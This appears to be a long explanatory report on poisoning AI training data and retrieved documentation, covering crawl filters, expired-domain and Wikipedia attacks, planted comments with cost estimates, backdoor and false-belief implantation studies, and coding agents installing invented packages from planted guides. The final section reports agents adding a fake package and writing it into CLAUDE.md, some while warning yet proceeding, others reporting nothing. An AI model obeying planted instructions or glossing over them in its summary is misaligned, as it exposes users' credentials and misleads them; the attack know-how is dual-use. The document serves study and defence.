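A crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, the public web archive, saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so it misses anything a browser would load afterwards.

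Another program then extracts the text and drops menus and other clutter. Its settings determine whether comments under an article are kept. Graf and colleagues used software that usually keeps them. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages extracted with software that leaves comments out, so a false statement planted in a comment would be unlikely to enter the collection.

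Developers then filter the pages. Simple rules remove pages that are very short, very long or repetitive, a language classifier keeps pages in the language the developer wants, and a quality classifier scores the rest. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter removed another 2.5%, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). Developers also delete duplicates, which cut the German collection from 786 million texts to 111 million. Some then have a language model rewrite the remaining pages in cleaner prose.

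None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the filters on output from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. They found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. They also tested the filters on text from tools that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The filters kept 16.4% of this text, but 91.9% after a trivial change to its punctuation.

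Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one maze page in FineWeb, a widely used training collection. A single page is unlikely to affect a model, but this one entered the collection without anyone breaking into a developer's systems.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could change it.

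Some large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys it controls the pictures that later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections for $60. They bought a few domains themselves, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private test, changing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a collection, made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

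Wikipedia is harder to poison because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots, which copied articles in a predictable order. If someone changed an article shortly before it was copied, the false version would stay in the snapshot even after an editor had corrected the live page. From the timing of past snapshots and corrections, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

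Six of the image collections now publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects many pictures with harmless changes. In one collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original fingerprints, because websites resize and recompress pictures. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include editors' corrections. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the expired-domain attack.

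Neither remedy works for the web as a whole, where pages change all the time and no trusted earlier copy exists.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied planting text in reader comments, which requires neither buying a domain nor careful timing. Many blogs and news sites allow comments, and a crawler that saves an article may save its comments too. Someone could post the false advice about router passwords under hundreds of articles on home wifi.

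The researchers multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page survives filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software. It captured 71.9% of them. Finally, they applied the filters used for Olmo 3's training data. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Together:

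0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The planted comments had little effect on whether pages survived filtering, since 7.2% of similar pages survived with their original comments. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a few added lines seldom change the result. This may also be why the survival rate did not significantly improve when GPT-4.1 revised the comments over several rounds.

An attacker who picked pages at random would need about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, attempts to get 250 planted documents into the training set. About 97% of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, which anyone can see before trying. For an attacker who visits only pages with comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and 250 surviving documents would take around 6,300 posted comments.

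Other obstacles raise the number again. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted a comment from someone without an account. Moderators and spam filters would delete some comments, and the crawler would have to visit after the comment appeared. Graf and colleagues' estimate leaves these losses out because, to avoid harming anyone, they posted only to copies of websites on their own machines. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and large AI companies don't publish theirs.

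To reach 0.13% of the documents, about twice as many as Wikipedia supplies, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it. Each comment would be only a few lines on someone else's page. The comparison with Wikipedia therefore makes comments look more powerful than they are.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, which suggests that buying advertisements is not an easy way to plant text there, even if the advertisements run on thousands of pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

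They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. The test covered only ads that networks place automatically. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so a crawler would save it like any other article.

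Rewriting pages removes some kinds of poison much better than others, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence even when it is false. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents. Harmful answers meant to appear after a trigger survived in 70%, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, which would disable most of those backdoors. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

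### Where the number 250 comes from

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had previously described the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

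Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed normal practice in training larger models on more text, so the largest model's training set had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest's. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each training run three times. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

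The team implanted a simple behaviour: the model produced gibberish when a particular trigger phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. They chose this partly because they could measure it without post-training. They got a similar result with a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

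Even for triggered behaviour, the number of poisoned examples needed can vary. Souly and colleagues found that it hardly changed during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) when they increased the clean data a hundredfold. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which it depended on the model, the amount of clean data and how many examples the model processed at a time. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones taught Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German, but 400 did not.

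### When genuine documents compete

A trigger phrase is a data void that the attacker creates. The phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents. A false claim about a real subject, by contrast, has to compete with everything true that people have written about it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's belief follows the share of documents supporting each claim. If 20 genuine pages give the right reset procedure for a cheap router and 250 planted pages give a wrong one, the planted pages make up 93% of the total. If there are 100,000 genuine pages about a famous phone, 250 planted pages make up only 0.25%.

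Experiments support the general idea that conflicting statements compete. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in training data, the more likely a model is to recall it. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four small models on pairs of conflicting facts, and the models gave the two answers almost equal probability. For Qwen3 4B, each answer got 0.37, compared with 0.60 for an answer that no other fact contradicted.

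In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of statements that were false.

| Share of statements that were false | How often the models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% |

The models had learned the right answers long before, which may explain why an even split produced the false answer less than a third of the time. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of false statements rose along with their share, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. Common facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which fits the competition account badly because a model has presumably read the common facts more often.

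There is also no sign of a threshold at 250 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500, so most of the gain came well before 250 documents.

Small amounts of false text can have a measurable effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to draw them out, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

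So 250 is a poor guide to how many pages it takes to plant a false belief. The number could conceivably be lower for a subject nobody else has written about, and it is probably far higher for a well-known one.

### How much survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments, which is a more direct test of claims that face competition. The comments praised one company in each of three rival pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) for reasons such as safety or cost. The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch, with the comments making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training data.

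To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to a sentence favouring Citroën with the probability of the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no bias would favour the attacker's choice about half of the time, and models trained on clean data did so in 52–55% of cases. The researchers repeated the test after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, which used only clean examples. These are the results for the largest dose:

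| Parameters | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the planted text worked about equally well on models of every size, but the larger models kept much less of the effect afterwards. The table shows results for text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the bias in the largest model disappeared after tuning.

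The smallest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after it. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose comes to about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of average length. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need between 7 and 8 million attempts on random pages to get that many comments into the data and shift the tuned model by about two points.

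The test is limited because whether Citroën is better than Renault is largely a matter of opinion, and a claim that contradicts a settled fact might be harder to plant. A small change in probabilities may also never affect a chatbot's answers, and it is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines that question in models trained on false documents.

The effect may not keep shrinking in commercial models, which are far larger than any of these. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 0.1% of the training data could make an agent run an attacker's command even after clean post-training. This happened more often in larger models, but 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any size they tested.

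## What a model believes after training on false documents

Suppose a model is trained on enough fake router manuals that it recommends keeping the factory password whenever someone asks. The same model might still tell people to change the password in a general guide to home security, or retract its advice as soon as someone questions it. In that case it has only learned to repeat a sentence, which is less dangerous than a false belief that affects everything it writes about routers.

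Researchers usually say that a model believes a claim if it consistently acts as though the claim were true. They leave open whether a model has anything like a human belief. Studies differ mainly in how much behaviour they check. Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to a true and a false ending of the same sentence, and treated the ending it rated more probable as its belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues required more in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), which tested whether a model uses a claim in related tasks and keeps to it when challenged, and whether the claim looks like ordinary knowledge inside the network.

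### An invented world in 40,000 documents

The method the researchers tested most closely was synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use it to give a model a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it, and then see how it behaves. The method also shows what planted documents could do under conditions no outsider could arrange, with thousands of consistent documents and no filter to remove them.

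Slocum and colleagues first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. They then had a language model write news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. When trained without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

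They did this for 24 false claims, usually one at a time and in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports the model has read |
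| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For comparison, they also put the claims in the model's standing instructions, and tried a technique that edits individual associations in the weights directly.

### Using a false fact and defending it

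One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model used the false temperature, the researchers made three requests that didn't mention it: software for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

Models trained on the documents usually acted on the false claim in practical tasks, unless the claim was egregious. Some claims also affected distant subjects. The false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Putting the claim in a model's instructions worked about as well on these tests, but the direct edits mostly failed.

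To challenge the models, the researchers then told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Most claims implanted by training survived all three challenges. The trained models often tried to persuade the opposing model with details from the invented world, whereas models given the claim only in their instructions often gave it up.

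Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and instructed it to look for contradictions. Its answers hardly changed, and it changed position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

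Belief in egregious claims was less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Testing this model with a single question would have been misleading.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's activity to label a statement true or false. On most implanted claims, the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false. They then built stricter probes for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may be detecting some quirk of the generated documents, which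 used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages, so a difference in activity doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim.

A claim's plausibility to a model before training on the false documents predicted well whether training would implant it. The probability that the model initially gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained around 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. A wrong reset procedure for a cheap router would therefore be much easier to implant than advice to keep the factory password, which contradicts much of the security material in the model's earlier training data.

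### Labels that do not protect

Before training, Slocum and colleagues showed Llama samples of the fake documents and asked how machine-written they looked. Llama rated the samples on most subjects as highly synthetic, but training on the same documents still changed what it believed.

The researchers then added a notice to the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified which parts were false. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and said no. A more conspicuous label, which attributed the document to a country called Makebelievistan, worked no better.

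This probably happens because training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. In a document about baking at 450°F, a model predicts the later sentences better if it has learned the temperature, whatever the first line says. Judging whether to trust the document is a separate skill, which the model uses when a person asks it to. That skill apparently has no effect during training, but Slocum and colleagues could not tell whether the model doesn't use it then or uses it without effect.

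One intervention that did work was training a model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, without changing its ordinary knowledge. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents protected the model only partly.

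These results are relevant to bixonimania, the invented eye disease. One of the fake preprints includes a statement that the whole paper is made up, so any careful reader would ignore it. A model trained on the full text might still learn to treat the disease as real, because a new eye condition caused by screens is plausible. Two preprints are far fewer documents than the experiments used, but other pages repeated the claim without that statement.

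The sources named in a document also mattered much less in training than they do in the context window. Schuster and colleagues had found that models reading two conflicting tables favour the one from a government agency. But when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, belief in the claims stayed the same. Stating the claim clearly, keeping the documents consistent and varying them had much larger effects. Thousands of paraphrases of one text taught a model to give the false answer when asked directly, but many different kinds of document made it far more likely to use the claim in related reasoning.

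### Belief from a prompt

A page that a chatbot retrieves changes only the context window, so it is more like a claim in the model's instructions than one trained into its weights. Sutradhar and Roger compared prompted and trained belief in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in its prompt, so researchers would not have to train a new model for each claim.

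A model counted as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. By this measure, an ordinary Qwen3-8B believed almost none of the claims in its prompt. It often acted on false claims, but nearly always mentioned the prompt as their source.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They tested it on false facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% without this training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When the model had to reason about consequences or make estimates, it came close to models trained specifically on the fact being tested, except on events after its training data ended. But it abandoned the false fact more often than those models did when a user twice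 objected that reliable sources said the opposite.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in the network's internal activity, using a technique that translates this activity into the words it points towards. When the ordinary model read a false claim in its prompt, the technique produced words such as "false" and "wrong". These words largely disappeared in the model trained to believe its prompt and in models trained on documents about that particular claim.

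Training a model not to mention its prompt could also teach it to hide the source of a claim it doesn't believe. The researchers acknowledge this problem for a later training stage, which directly rewarded the model for omitting the source. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts in its prompt but did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following its instructions.

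When researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 facts and varied the number of documents, they also tested it on other facts, which they placed in its prompt. The results therefore show how readily a model learns to accept facts given in its prompt, not how many documents it takes to plant a fact in its weights.

A chatbot that has retrieved the fake router manual can therefore name its source, and may drop the advice if the owner objects. A model that learned the same advice in training can't look up where it came from and is more likely to defend it. The comparison is imperfect because these experiments put the claims in the model's standing instructions, which carry more authority than a web page.

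### Guess the Capital

A false fact that a model has learned may affect a summary or a decision without appearing in an answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured this with a game. They trained models on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the same number of true sentences. Then they had each model supply the information for a choice among eight cities.

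A fixed program holds eight cards, each naming a capital city, including Paris and Berlin. It asks the model seven questions, each listing four of the cities and asking whether the capital of France is among them. The model isn't shown the full set of cards or told that its answers will decide anything. The program then picks the city that fits the most answers. For any two cities, four of the seven questions list one but not the other, so one wrong answer cannot change the result.

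In this invented example, false training has partly confused the model:

| Question | Paris on the list? | Berlin on the list? | Madrid on the list? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin. The model answered 1 and 2 as if France's capital were Berlin, and 5 and 6 as if it were Paris. Its answers now fit Paris, Berlin and Madrid on five questions out of seven each, although no document connected Madrid with France. The program breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer. If three of the four separating answers had fit Berlin, the program would have picked Berlin.

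Tian and Rizoiu tested eight open models after training them on 1,000 false sentences for each altered capital. The direct test column in the table shows the share of comparisons in which the model assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one. The other columns compare each model with its counterpart trained on true text.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | Rise in false choices in the game (points) | Fall in correct choices in the game (points) |
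|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 10.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 3.8 | 5.3 |

The direct test suggests that the false training succeeded almost completely, but the models seldom acted on it in the game. The game's tolerance for errors explains part of the gap. On single questions that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false one 42% of the time, which is clearly more than the 27–29% for truthfully trained models but far below 100%.

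The models in *Believe It or Not* did use false claims in many kinds of tasks, but their training material was very different. The smaller Qwen models learned the false capitals from short sentences built on five templates, and Slocum and colleagues found that such uniform text teaches direct answers much better than related reasoning. A false capital of France is also an egregious claim, the kind their models held least firmly.

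A model can also pass the direct test but make worse decisions. With 500 false sentences per capital, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These seemingly unaffected facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5-billion-parameter model switched from the right city to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The preference for the true answer had become much weaker but had not quite reversed.

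### The arson story

Real misinformation usually contains more than one changed fact. In January 2020, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. The police had reported that 183 people faced legal action of various kinds over fires, including 24 charged with lighting fires on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters, according to the paper's appendix) on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of its further training. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or unrelated background text. They then asked each for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, making 12 requests to each of three separately trained copies.

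Models trained on the false posts claimed there had been arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the background text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 claims. The three copies trained on the false posts made 5, 2 and 8 claims, so the exact rate is uncertain, but no copy in the other groups made more than one.

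Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately and found that the models had learned the story from the wording. Passages that described arrests for arson led models to assert arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that described charges over alleged offences never led models to assert arrests, even with the wrong number.

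Late in training, the models exposed to the false posts said that 183 people had been charged in only 3 of 48 replies, down from 22. The researchers used these replies to decide whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, and the share of wrong decisions still rose from 81% to 90%. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is also above both limits, so those decisions stayed wrong. Much of the error came from not knowing the right number, since models trained on unrelated text were wrong in 71% of decisions and no model gave the right number at the end of training. Models trained on corrected posts were wrong in 50% of decisions.

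The models trained on the false documents stopped claiming that people had been arrested for arson when the prompt correctly explained the difference between charges and other legal action. None of their 12 answers made the claim, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Retraining on the truth

More training does not always remove a false claim from a model. Tian and Rizoiu first removed the false sentences about capitals and continued training on text that didn't mention the affected countries. Across three runs of a Qwen model, the number of prompts that produced the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

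Further training on the true capitals restored the models' direct answers. In one experiment, where false sentences had replaced the true ones, the retrained models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. Yet they picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than choosing at random from eight cards. Models that had not been trained on the false capitals picked the right city in 88.4% of games after the same retraining.

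To check that further training had not caused the damage by itself, the researchers compared retraining on the truth with an equal amount of training on neutral text:

extra change = (P_truth − P_neutral) − (A_truth − A_neutral)

After retraining on the truth, models that began with false training were less accurate in the game than models that began with true training, by 67, 27 and 72 percentage points in the three runs. Retraining therefore did far more harm to the models that began with false training.

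These models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions, and said yes about half of the time whether the right answer was yes or no. They rarely went back to the false capitals, choosing them in only 25 of 825 games. A developer who checked only whether the model now named Paris would have considered it repaired.

The damage was much smaller when the original training had included true sentences alongside the false ones, as web data normally does. Retraining then restored the direct answers in nearly 99% of comparisons, and the models still chose correctly in 83% of games, down from 89% before retraining. Similar retraining also harmed Llama and Gemma models that had never been trained on false capitals, so the near-total collapse may be specific to one model and an unusually severe kind of poisoning.

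### Smaller doses

These experiments used far more false text than an outsider could easily plant. In *Believe It or Not*, belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on random web pages, an outsider would need about 1.5 million attempts to get even 2,000 comments included, and each comment would be much shorter than one of these documents. In the capital game, false sentences made up about 35% of the training text for the smaller Qwen models.

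The false text also came after the models' ordinary training, so little or no later training could have weakened its effect. Planted web pages would normally enter much earlier, scattered among billions of others, and the developer would then post-train the model. This difference may explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the larger models kept less of a planted bias, but only after further training on clean examples.

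Most of the models were small by current standards. The bushfire results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Sutradhar and Roger tested none above 27 billion. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in GPT-4.1, a commercial model, and found that it believed them especially strongly. However, they had to train it on conversations because OpenAI does not let customers train it on plain documents.

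The medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, comes closer to a real attack because it poisoned the original training data, and only one token in 100,000. According to Tian and Rizoiu, clinical reviewers judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage. The 4.8% rise they found measures how often a model gives harmful answers, not how firmly it holds any particular claim.

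Scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on them would have noticed nothing wrong. Alber and colleagues also proposed checking answers against a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical relationships. Tian and Rizoiu likewise found that a general test of 14,042 questions did not distinguish training on false facts from training on true ones in Qwen3.5-9B. After training on false capitals, the model scored 4.4 points below the original, but a copy trained on true capitals lost almost as much. The 0.3-point difference between the two trained copies was too small to distinguish from chance.

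## How coding agents act on planted documentation

A coding agent can read bad advice and act on it within seconds, whereas a person who gets it from a chatbot still has to carry it out and may hesitate.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a small program that records every time the home router drops its connection. The agent finds a guide to programming the router. Most of the guide is accurate, but someone planted it, and its list of required libraries includes one that the same person uploaded to a package registry. Four things can then happen:

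1. The agent copies the library's name into the project's list of dependencies, which are the outside libraries a program needs.
2. The agent runs the install command, which downloads the library.
3. The library's own code runs, either during installation or when the program first loads it.
4. That code has the programmer's permissions, so it can read saved passwords, the keys to cloud services and the source code of other projects.

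The guide's only false claim is that the program needs the extra library.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, describe an "install gap" in which nothing checks a package's name, source or version between when it appears in a document and when its code runs. The gap is older than AI agents. In 2022, attackers gave a malicious package the same name as an internal component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the package stole login keys from people who ran the standard installation. Someone who types an install command by hand has a chance to notice an odd name or an unfamiliar web address, but many agents run such commands without asking.

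*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that work on securing the software supply chain concentrates on malicious code and the systems that build and distribute software. These security frameworks don't cover the natural-language instructions in a project's documentation.

### Two links of trust

In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied an earlier arrangement, in which a model writes code and a person installs whatever the code needs. An attack then depends on both the model relying on a planted document and the programmer trusting the model.

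Malicious packages have been in public registries for years, and most did little damage because few people came across them. A model that relies on its prior knowledge is unlikely to recommend one, since it strongly favors famous libraries. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to complete a line of code that loads a machine-learning library, it chose scikit-learn in all 100 attempts, but a retrieved document can overcome this preference.

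To measure how often, the researchers built collections of programming documents and added poisoned versions that recommended a fake library in place of a real one. They did not know the test questions and prepared the documents using a separate set of similar ones. Each model read the ten documents that the search ranked highest and then wrote code. The attack counted as successful only if the code loaded the fake library. These are some of the results:

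| Real library (language) | Fake name | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | matplotlib_safe | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| seaborn (Python) | malware_seaborn | 53% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| requests (Python) | requstss | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | rsscraper | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | uuid_safe | 10% | 1% | 4% | 5% |

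The paper's abstract gives success rates above 50% for matplotlib and seaborn, but most models tested were well below that. Some question sets were also tiny. Every seaborn result is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 questions, and the 13% for the misspelled "requstss" looks like one question out of eight.

As with PoisonedRAG, much of what the models read was planted. For matplotlib, more than seven of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned on average. The attack on matplotlib began to work against DeepSeek-V3 once poisoned documents made up more than 3% of the documents that mentioned the library, or about 0.01% of the whole collection.

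The kind of name mattered a lot. Names with endings such as "safe" or "v2", which suggested an improved edition, often succeeded in Python and Rust. Most misspellings did worse because the models corrected them. The models accepted even the name "malware_seaborn".

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The second link has changed too. In Ye and colleagues' scenario, the programmer copies the code, gets an error about a missing library and installs the library. A coding agent can see the same error and install it without the programmer.

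### A poisoned guide in Context Hub

The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub, a shared store of documentation for coding agents. Anyone can propose a document, and once a maintainer accepts it, agents can fetch it when they need it. In March 2026 the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what a poisoned document there could do. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (Shmueli, 2026) describes two fake guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used payment service, and one for Plaid Link, a less familiar service for connecting bank accounts.

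Each guide included an invented package in its installation steps and code examples. It also included an instruction for the agent to add the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidelines that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads. Shmueli checked that neither package existed and served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub, so nothing reached the public store.

Claude Code then set up a project from one of the guides, using the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet or Opus (from smallest to largest). Shmueli ran each model ten times per guide at each of four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. Each of the 240 runs started from a clean folder in an isolated environment. A script searched the resulting files for the fake package's name.

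| What happened | Guide | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake package written into the code and dependency list | Plaid | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| | Stripe | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Fake package written into CLAUDE.md | Plaid | 35 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| | Stripe | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Agent warned the user | Plaid | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
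| | Stripe | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned a problem, so a programmer who read only its reply would have seen working code and a normal summary. In some runs, Sonnet warned the user that the package was suspicious but added it to the project anyway.

Sonnet did somewhat better with more reasoning effort. Across both guides, it wrote the package into 13 of 20 projects at the lowest effort level, 4 of 20 at the second highest, and 7 of 20 at the highest. Opus did worse on one measure with more effort. With the Stripe guide, it recorded the package in CLAUDE.md in one of ten runs at the lowest level and in four to six of ten at the other levels.

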